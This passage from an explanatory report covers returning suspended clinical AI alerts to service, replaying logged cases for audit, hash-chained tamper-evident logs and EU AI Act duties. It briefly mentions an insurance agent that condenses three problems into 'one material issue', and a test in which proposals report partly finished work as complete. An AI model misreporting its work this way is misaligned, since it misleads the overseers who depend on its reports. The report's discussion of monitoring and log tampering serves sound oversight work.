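Most of the evidence for returning a system to service comes from shadow mode. Yousef and colleagues say that a silent trial can test the software's accuracy on incoming cases, its speed and technical reliability, and whether the hospital's data suit it. A silent trial cannot measure how the output would affect clinicians' decisions and workload or patients' outcomes.

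Shadow results can also differ from results in use even when the model has not changed. Once clinicians can see the alert again, their treatment may prevent the septic shock it predicted and make a correct warning look wrong. If this made another 3% of recommendations seem wrong, a healthy alert's apparent error rate would rise to 8%, and the two-week rule would suspend it again after about ten weeks. Judging each recommendation on the information available at the time reduces this problem.

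A suspension may also change the input data. If the alert used to prompt nurses to order lactate tests, they may order fewer while it is off, and the model will then have more missing values in shadow mode than it would in use. The error rate among the hidden recommendations could be too high for that reason alone.

A limited trial on one ward lets the hospital see what happens when clinicians receive the advice again. For new software, Yousef and colleagues recommend a silent trial followed by a controlled trial, in which staff see the output and the laboratory compares results with a suitable alternative. For the sepsis alert, the wards where it is still off could provide the comparison. If the hospital has five equal wards and the alert is still degraded, a one-ward trial exposes clinicians to about 20 extra wrong recommendations a week instead of 100.

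The trial needs more reviews per ward than ordinary monitoring does. At the usual ten reviews a week, one window of 50 would take five weeks to fill and three windows would take 15 weeks, so the hospital should move its reviewers to the trial ward. It should also choose a ward where the fault used to appear, because a trial on a ward whose blood samples never go to the second analyser would pass without testing the repair.

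Stored cases are the quickest way to test a repair, because the hospital can rerun hundreds of them in a day, including the ones that tripped the breaker. These reruns show whether the repair works on known failures, but not how the system will handle patients who have arrived since or whether the live data feed is working.

### Automatic return or human approval

A household circuit breaker cuts the current by itself but stays off until someone resets it by hand. Software circuit breakers usually restore service automatically after a successful test. A hospital has to choose between manual and automatic reset for each kind of failure.

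Automatic return is faster and more consistent than human approval. If a committee that meets once a month has to approve each return, an alert that is working properly stays off for an extra two weeks on average, and patients go without its correct warnings during that time. Reviewers may also give in to pressure from a supplier or from staff who want the alert back, or approve a return without studying the evidence.

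The main argument for human approval is that the software cannot measure everything that matters. It can count clean weeks, but the alternating alert can have three of them without any repair, and 150 cases are too few to rule out a grave error. A person has to judge whether the explanation for the failure is convincing and whether the repair fits that explanation.

How a sepsis alert returns to service should probably depend on why it was stopped. If a data feed stopped and then resumed, the software can confirm the repair directly, and the alert could return automatically after a short test. If reviewers found too many wrong recommendations, a clinician and an engineer should both sign off, and they should be able to do so within a day or two instead of waiting for a committee. Yousef and colleagues similarly call for named clinical and technical owners to approve a first launch. Their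 proposed checklist scores software out of 100, but a high total cannot make up for an unmet critical requirement. Likewise, a run of clean weeks should not outweigh an unexplained death when deciding whether to restore an alert.

### Rules that others have published

The most detailed rule comes from Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, a November 2026 preprint about software that decides by itself when to replace a model. It works as follows:

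1. A detector reports drift. The software retrains the model only if at least 70% of the cases in the planned training set have known outcomes and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person.
2. The new model handles one case in five until 300 of them have known outcomes.
3. It then handles every case until another 600 have known outcomes, while the old model runs in shadow mode.
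4. The new model stays if it has done sufficiently better than the old one. If it does clearly worse, or the input data look corrupt, the old model returns.
5. After a return caused by corrupt data, the software refuses to retrain until 200 cases in a row have passed its input checks, or until a fixed wait has ended.

The last step is a clean-run rule, but unlike a clinical one, it only delays retraining, because the old model stays in service throughout. It also defines a case as clean if its input data look normal, whether or not the prediction was right. When Sadeghian and colleagues replaced values at random, their checks caught 99.9% of the corrupt cases. The checks caught only 0.5% when they changed the units of some values and deleted others, although this fault raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points. They had designed this fault to escape the checks, but it closely resembles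 the lactate example, and a run of 200 "clean" cases would not have protected against it.

The fixed wait is also unsuitable for a hospital, because the passage of time is not evidence of a repair. It does help when a laboratory permanently adopts a new lactate test. The readings may never match the old normal range again, in which case no window would count as clean under a rule that compares them with that range. But it is better to have somebody set a new normal range after the repair.

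Sadeghian and colleagues tested the whole design on 13 streams of data, such as electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensors. Five were real streams with added faults. They scored each method by its correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. When retraining lowered the score no more than one wrong prediction did, methods that retrained freely and skipped the trial stages scored best or tied for best on every stream. Removing the trial stages from the full design improved its score on 11 of the 13. The full design beat all three of the simplest alternatives only when the penalty for retraining was far larger, and it did so clearly on four streams. On another stream, which they added after seeing earlier results, retraining resumed when the hold was released according to its cause, but not when the hold used a single fixed wait.

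These results show that trial stages delay good models and reject some that would have helped. However, the scoring treats every wrong prediction as equally bad, and a hospital may accept a lower average score for protection against a rare dangerous model. The delay would also be much longer in a hospital. At 50 reviewed cases a week, collecting the 900 known outcomes that the two stages require would take 18 weeks.

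ClinGuard, the Duke design that supervises care-coordination software, lowers a system's autonomy automatically but relies on people to raise it. Wu and colleagues describe the procedure for the confidence limits used in ClinGuard's checks in an appendix. If staff override too many decisions based on a limit, that limit goes back into shadow mode. The hospital then collects enough cases to estimate needless referrals and missed problems. Clinicians who did not write the rules judge a sample that includes extra cases near the limit, and the owner of the procedure chooses a new setting and records the reason. The limit can return to use only after this review.

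Wu and colleagues suggest a few hundred cases for each procedure and hospital unit, which they describe as an unvalidated working minimum. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a grave error would still be consistent with a rate of 1%. The extra cases near the limit are useful for choosing a setting, but their error rate differs from that of ordinary cases. The appendices list stable rates of blocked actions, few reversals and prompt completion as conditions for raising the autonomy level, but give no numbers or required run of clean windows.

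In pathology, Yousef and colleagues recommend temporarily suspending a system when safety is threatened. After a change to the scanner, sample staining, software or model, the laboratory should assess the effect and, "where warranted", revalidate the system before reactivating it. They leave each laboratory to decide when revalidation is warranted and how many cases it requires.

| Rule | What it controls | What allows return | Who decides | Evidence |
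|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghian and colleagues | Retraining and replacing models | Two trial stages for a new model; 200 clean cases or a fixed wait before retraining resumes | Software | 13 non-clinical data streams |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | The health rating of servers under load | Three windows in a better state | Software | Tuning and use at Meta |
| Yousef and colleagues | AI in pathology | Assessment of the change, with revalidation where warranted | Laboratory staff | Expert recommendation |
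| Wu and colleagues | Confidence limits in care-coordination software | Shadow mode, a few hundred cases and clinicians' review | Owner of the procedure, after review | Specification, with a trial planned |

None of these four papers reports a clinical trial of its rule for returning a system to service. The case for requiring three clean weeks therefore depends on the arithmetic above and on whether its assumptions hold at a given hospital.

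### When the model has changed before its return

If engineers retrain the sepsis model during the suspension, the run of clean weeks has to start again. Wu and colleagues apply the same principle in ClinGuard, where a new model or set of rules invalidates the old baseline. Yousef and colleagues add that engineers should investigate the cause of a shift before retraining, rather than retrain automatically after every shift. A model retrained on the second analyser's low readings might do worse once the laboratory repaired the machine.

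The hospital can compare the two versions efficiently by running both in shadow mode on the same cases. Sadeghian and colleagues count only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest contain no information about which is better. If the new version alone is right in a cases and the old version alone in b, they calculate

z = (a − b) / √(a + b).

If the new model alone is right in 12 of 150 cases and the old one alone in 4, z is 8/4 = 2. Sadeghian and colleagues accept a new model at z = 1, a threshold that a model no better than the old one would reach about 16% of the time. A hospital might require 1.64, which lowers that chance to about 5%. The new model also has to complete its own run of clean weeks before it goes into service, because it could beat a degraded model and still not be good enough.

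The change may also need a regulator's permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to an AI medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Wu and colleagues describe a plan in which the manufacturer lists the permitted changes to the model and its data before the product ships. If the plan covers retraining on a new lactate test, the manufacturer can do so under the conditions already agreed. If it does not, the manufacturer may have to apply to the FDA again, and the alert could be off for much longer than any run of clean weeks would require.

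A manufacturer therefore has good reason to consider likely repairs, such as recalibrating the scores or retraining on recent patients, when it writes the plan. A hospital buying the alert should ask which repairs the plan covers and which its own staff may make. Going back to an earlier authorised version may avoid the question of whether the plan covers the repair, if that version still suits the hospital's current patients and tests.

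Permission to change a model does not show that the new version works on a particular hospital's wards. Yousef and colleagues say the laboratory is responsible for checking that an authorisation covers its intended use of the software. They also note that the rules for laboratory-developed software differ between countries, so a hospital that built its own sepsis model would have to find out which changes are allowed before a fault forces it to retrain the model.

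## Replaying past cases for clinical audit

A hospital can use replay to reproduce what the system did for one patient, to test a new threshold or model before release, or to reconstruct an incident that affected many patients. Each use needs different records, and a hospital that did not keep them at the time usually can't recreate them.

| Stored item | Reproducing one patient's result | Testing a new threshold or model | Reconstructing an incident |
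|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as known at that moment | Needed | Needed for a new model | Needed for every affected patient |
| Model and rule versions | Needed | Needed to compare old and new | Needed, with the time of each change |
| Confidence | Needed to check the rerun | Enough by itself to apply a new threshold | Needed |
| Threshold | Needed | Needed to compare old and new | Needed, with the time of each change |
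| Breaker state | Needed | Needed to separate live cases from shadow ones | Needed, with the reason for each change |
| What was displayed | Needed | Needed to tell which outcomes the advice may have changed | Needed |
| Clinician's response | Not needed | Needed for the same reason | Needed |
| Confirmed outcome | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

A new model may also use data that the old one ignored, so a hospital that stores only the current model's inputs limits which models it can test.

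### A withheld alert without the breaker state

Suppose the hospital's circuit breaker suspends the sepsis alert at 14:00 on 10 March. At 06:10 the next morning, the alert calculates a 93% risk of sepsis for one patient. The threshold for recommending an assessment is 90%, but the alert is running in shadow mode, so the nurse sees only the out-of-service notice. The patient goes into septic shock at 11:00. In June, the family asks why there was no warning.

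| Field | Stored value |
|---|---|
| Sepsis risk | 93% |
| Threshold | 90% |
| Result | Withheld |
| Breaker state | Open on all wards since 14:00 on 10 March |

Without the last row, an auditor would probably assume that the system withheld the alert because its confidence was low. Rerunning the case gives a confidence of 93%, which is above the threshold, so the auditor would conclude that the abstention rule failed. Engineers would then look for a fault that doesn't exist, and the hospital may tell the family that the software malfunctioned. With the last row, the auditor can see that the alert worked as designed, and can instead ask whether the breaker should have tripped and whether the nurse used the checklist that replaced the alert.

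The same gap would distort the hospital's statistics. If the alert normally gives a recommendation in 80% of cases and is out of service for four weeks of the year, counting those weeks as abstentions lowers its apparent coverage to about 74%.

The log should record the breaker's state both when the software calculated the score and when the nurse opened the chart. Otherwise, an auditor might think the nurse ignored the score from 13:59 on Tuesday, when the chart she opened at 14:05 showed only the notice.

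### Exact replay

Exact replay tests whether the same software still produces the same result from the same data. It relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash.

1. Retrieve the inputs that had reached the system at that moment, and compare their hash with the stored one.
2. Load the versions of the model, rules, thresholds and breaker that were in use.
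3. Run the case.
4. Compare the new result with the stored result.

In *CT-PrepAgent*, Fan, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of replay on software that prepares CT scans for other programs to analyse but gives no clinical advice. A language model chooses from a fixed set of options, such as which of several scans in a patient's file to use, and ordinary software carries out the choice. Replay starts from the stored choice, without calling the language model again.

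Fan and colleagues replayed nine stored decisions unchanged, and the software accepted all nine. They then replayed nine altered versions, and the software rejected them all. It rejected the three with changed inputs and the three with changed plans before processing anything, and the three with changed outputs after processing. Nine alterations are too few to show that the software is reliable, because a method that missed a quarter of all alterations would still catch nine out of nine about 7.5% of the time.

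### When the stored data have changed

Laboratories sometimes correct a result after the system has used it. Suppose that one morning in March the laboratory reports a normal lactate of 1.2 at 05:50, and the sepsis alert recommends no action at 06:10. At 09:30 the laboratory discovers that it had mixed up two samples and corrects the value to 4.8, which is dangerously high. If the hospital's database keeps only the corrected value, a replay in June will recommend an assessment, and the auditor will think that the alert failed in March. The hospital should replay the case with 1.2 to test the software, and again with 4.8 to see how much the laboratory's mistake mattered.

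Late results cause a similar error. A blood sample taken at 05:30 may not produce a result until 06:40. If replay sorts results by sample time, a replay of the system's 06:10 run will include a result that nobody had yet. Each result therefore needs two timestamps, one for when staff took the sample and one for when the result reached the system.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for insurance software that avoids the problem by never overwriting anything. In the paper's example, an agent approves a claim for $4,800, and a revised estimate then raises the loss to $7,200, an amount that requires a senior reviewer. The software adds the new figure to the log and keeps the old one. For each decision, it also records every input with its value and the version of the rules. An auditor can rebuild the case as it stood at any point without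 calling a model or looking anything up elsewhere.

The revised estimate also cancels the earlier approval, and changing the figure back would not restore it. In the sepsis example, the corrected lactate would trigger a new recommendation at 09:30, an hour and a half before the patient in the earlier case went into shock. Bhadane and colleagues ran 42 scripted cases, and their software identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. They compared the software with a system designed never to recheck an approval, so the result shows only that the software follows its own rules.

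Data from outside services need the same care. If a replay of Boston's faulty antiplatelet alerts queried the repaired drug-class service, it would receive correct data, and the fault would not appear. The hospital therefore has to store the response each alert originally received.

### Software that may not repeat itself

An assistant built on a language model can give two different answers to the same question, because these models usually generate each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off helps but does not guarantee identical text. Tiny rounding differences between computers can change which of two likely words the model produces, and everything after that word may then differ. The supplier may also change or withdraw the model.

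Asking the assistant the same question 20 times would show how often it makes a mistake today, but not what it told a doctor in March. A hospital should therefore store the full question, the parts of the chart that the assistant received, its version and settings, and its exact reply. Wu and colleagues take this approach in testing ClinGuard, the Duke software that supervises a language model. They call the model once, store its proposal, and replay only the fixed checks to see how they treat that proposal.

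Software that keeps learning after launch needs a more detailed log, because its settings can change between decisions. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) draws on three trials of such software. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing, and MiWaves does the same for people trying to reduce their cannabis use. Ghosh and colleagues call such a system reproducible in live use if the same inputs and model state lead to the same decision, and they suggest testing this by replaying logged states. The log would therefore need to include what the model had learned by the time of each decision, as well as its version number.

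The three trials ran most of the algorithm on central servers, which gave the researchers more control over logging. Software that runs on a phone or watch may have room to store only some of its intermediate results. Ghosh and colleagues warn that this can make it impossible to reconstruct the software's behaviour perfectly.

### Testing a change on stored cases

A hospital that wants to change a threshold or a model can first run the new version on old cases. ClinGuard's design requires this before any changed rule takes effect. The software lists the stored cases that the new rule would newly allow or newly block. Staff review the newly blocked cases, and a named person has to approve the newly allowed ones. Each rule also has to pass tests on cases it must catch, cases it must let through, and cases with too little information to decide.

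Totals can hide changes that cancel out, so the hospital needs a list of patients who gained a recommendation and a list of those who lost one. Suppose the old and new sepsis models each give recommendations for 800 of 1,000 stored patients, but 60 patients have gained a recommendation and 60 others have lost theirs. If 12 of the 60 new recommendations are wrong, the new model has a 20% error rate among these patients, for whom the old model abstained.

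ClinGuard is stricter about newly allowed cases because it supervises software that carries out actions. For a sepsis alert, a newly withheld recommendation may be just as dangerous, so the hospital should have a clinician examine the lists of both newly allowed and newly withheld cases.

A hospital that tries several thresholds on the same cases should correct for the number of tries, as in the binomial procedure described earlier, or set some cases aside for a final test.

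### ClinGuard's test with deliberate faults

Wu and colleagues also used replay to see whether ClinGuard's checks detect faults. They stored one proposal for each of 200 synthetic patients generated by the program Synthea and 100 patients from the MIMIC-IV research database. They then made five copies of each proposal, put one fault in each copy, and ran every copy alongside the original. A fault counted as caught only if the relevant check reacted to the altered copy and not to the original.

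| Fault added to the proposal | Caught, synthetic patients | Caught, MIMIC-IV patients |
|---|---|---|
| A required document removed | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| A reference to a policy that does not exist | 99.0% | 100% |
| A step taken before a required checkpoint | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-date patient information | 100% | 100% |
| Partly finished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

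The figures for missing documents are low mainly because none of the original records in the test data contained the screening form that ClinGuard requires before a move to a nursing facility, so the check already flagged them before any document was removed. Removing a document still changed ClinGuard's response from a request for revision to a block in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the others.

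The 56.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated definition. The check flagged all 200 synthetic originals, so by that definition it should have detected none of the missing documents. Wu and colleagues may have counted cases in which removing a document triggered an additional warning. Either way, the figure is a poor estimate of how often ClinGuard would detect a missing document in a hospital with complete records.

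The near-perfect results for the other faults are also less impressive than they look, because Wu and colleagues derived those faults from the checks. They acknowledge this and plan to collect faults from hospital incident reports and the first stage of their trial. The replay shows that the checks can detect known faults, but not that ClinGuard would let a sound proposal through, because no proposal reached approval in any of the bench tests.

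### Reconstructing an incident

To reconstruct an incident, a hospital has to put events from several systems in chronological order, including software changes and staff actions. In Boston, investigators could not tell from either change log why the lead-test reminder had stopped, so they needed backup tapes.

The log also has to include cases in which the system ran and produced nothing. If the Boston hospital had kept the inputs and result for every patient the amiodarone rule checked, it could have replayed the rule with the correct drug code and listed the patients who should have had a reminder. Instead, Wright and colleagues had to estimate the number of missing reminders from a trend.

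When a language-model assistant condenses a patient's chart before giving advice, the hospital should store the chart entries along with the summary so that auditors can check one against the other. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that reads three separate problems in a file and reports "one material issue". If the log keeps only that phrase, nobody can later find out that it was wrong.

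### Hash-chained logs

Staff or managers may have reasons to alter a log after a patient has been harmed. ClinGuard makes alterations detectable by storing the hash of each log entry in the next entry. If someone changes entry 500 from "withheld" to "shown", its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate the hashes stored in every later entry. ClinGuard also signs each entry with a secret key, so they would need that key too.

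Checking a chain of 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds on one workstation and found no errors. At 1,000 recommendations a week, that many entries would cover almost two years of the sepsis alert. Each entry took up about 480 bytes because it contains hashes and references rather than the patient's data. A full audit would also have to compare those hashes with the stored data, which would take longer.

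A chain makes tampering visible but does not prevent it. An administrator could delete the last 200 of 1,000 entries, and the remaining 800 would still form a valid chain. Someone with enough access could also replace both the log and the program that checks it. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest hash to an outside organisation at regular intervals, store the log on media that nobody can overwrite, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. If the hospital sends the hash once a night, the outside record can't show whether someone has deleted entries made since the last hash was sent.

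The chain also preserves false entries. If the software records the breaker as closed when it is open, the auditor will find an intact record of the wrong state. Actions that bypass the logging software, such as a technician switching off an alert directly in the database, leave no entry. To find these, the hospital has to compare the log with other records, for example by checking the number of logged scores against the number of patients on each ward.

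Wu and colleagues use an ordinary central log instead of a blockchain, which spreads copies among several parties who must agree on each entry. They argue that a blockchain within one hospital would add cost without strengthening the audit, though it might help organisations that have no shared authority, such as a hospital and an insurer. This seems right, since the main threat is a privileged insider, and an outside copy of the latest hash already addresses much of that threat.

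### What replay cannot show

Replay can show that the suspended alert would have recommended an assessment at 06:10, but not what the nurse would have done. She might have acted at once, dismissed the alert, or already been worried about the patient. The hospital could look at how nurses responded to similar alerts when the system was in service, but those alerts were for different patients on different days. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians also made different decisions when they saw wrong advice than when they saw none.

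Replay also has the treatment bias that complicates live monitoring. It can't undo the effects of the original advice on patients' outcomes, so it tends to favour removing alerts that worked. Suppose an alert prompted staff to assess and treat 100 patients, and a proposed threshold would have removed the alert for 30 of them. If only three of those 30 developed septic shock, the other 27 alerts would look needless in replay. But if prompt treatment prevented shock in nine of those 27 patients, removing the alerts would have put those nine at risk.

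The recorded data also depend on the advice given at the time. An alert at 06:10 may lead a nurse to order a lactate test, whose result enters the record at 07:00. In replay, a new model that would not have issued the alert still receives that result, although the nurse might not have ordered the test without the alert. For each patient, replay is fully reliable only until the point where the new model would first have given different advice.

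Cases from shadow mode avoid most of this, because clinicians did not see the advice. But they only record care without the alert, so they can't show how much the alert would have helped. Ghosh and colleagues use data from earlier trials to simulate patients who respond to the software's decisions. A simulation can follow the consequences of different advice, but its results depend on its designers' assumptions about how people respond. To measure the effect on patients, a hospital needs a live comparison, such as introducing the change on some wards before others.

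### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace how they worked and identify risks. The people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard its output and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. An organisation with reason to believe the system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

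None of this requires an automatic circuit breaker or a run of clean windows before the system returns to service. The logging duty also does not list the fields needed for exact replay. A sepsis alert could meet the duty by logging only its scores and errors, which would not let the hospital reproduce how the alert handled a particular patient.

These duties apply to most AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lists the EU's two medical-device regulations among the product laws in the Act's Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the August 2028 date for products covered by that annex. The earlier date of 2 December 2027 applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* says the 2028 date covers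 devices that need assessment by an independent body, which generally include software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Annex III also includes the triage of emergency patients, so a sepsis alert that determines whom an emergency department sees first might fall under both annexes. According to the 2026 regulation, the manufacturer of such a product should follow the medical-device assessment procedure. This covers the procedure but not the date, so the manufacturer should take advice before relying on 2028.

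Many alerts already in use may stay outside these rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although different terms apply to systems for public authorities. A manufacturer that redesigned an old alert after a breaker had suspended it could therefore bring it under the Act. This gives the manufacturer a reason to avoid large repairs, even if patients need them.

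The details may still change. The European Commission can limit duties under the Act where medical-device law already gives equal protection, and Mondaq reports that the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to set out how. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

### How long to keep the records

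The AI Act's 2024 text requires logs to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. That is long enough to answer a family that asks in June about a night in March, but the amiodarone fault went unnoticed for more than three years. If the logs had been kept for only six months, the entries showing when and how the fault started would have been deleted by then. A hospital should keep the records for at least as long as a slow fault might go unnoticed, and probably for as long as a patient can bring a legal claim.

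The cost of storage is not the main obstacle. A hospital that scores 500 patients every 15 minutes produces about 17.5 million scores a year. These would take up about 8.5 gigabytes if each log entry were the size of ClinGuard's. The clinical inputs need more space, but the hospital can save much of it by storing each result once and linking it to every score that used it.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit what the hospital keeps. Replay needs a second copy of sensitive data, and that copy is useful only if nobody alters or deletes it. One solution is to store patients' data outside the hash chain and put only hashes of the data in the chain. The hospital can then delete a patient's data without breaking the chain, but it can no longer replay that patient's case.

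Hashing alone does not make the data anonymous. There are only about 40,000 possible dates of birth for living patients, so anyone could hash each one and look for a match. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. In ClinGuard's design, incident reports also share as little as possible. They contain hashes, software versions and the reasons for the decision, and refer to the full record instead of including the patient's notes.

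Different users of replay need different data. An engineer testing a threshold needs confidence scores and outcomes but not names, while someone answering a family's questions needs the identified record of one patient. Fan and colleagues also withhold identities from software, removing them before the language model receives any information about the scans.

The log also affects clinicians, because it shows who dismissed an alert and how quickly. If managers use it to discipline staff, nurses may accept every recommendation to protect themselves, and the hospital will no longer be able to use overrides to spot problems with the system. The hospital should decide who may see individual responses, and for what purpose, before it starts recording them.
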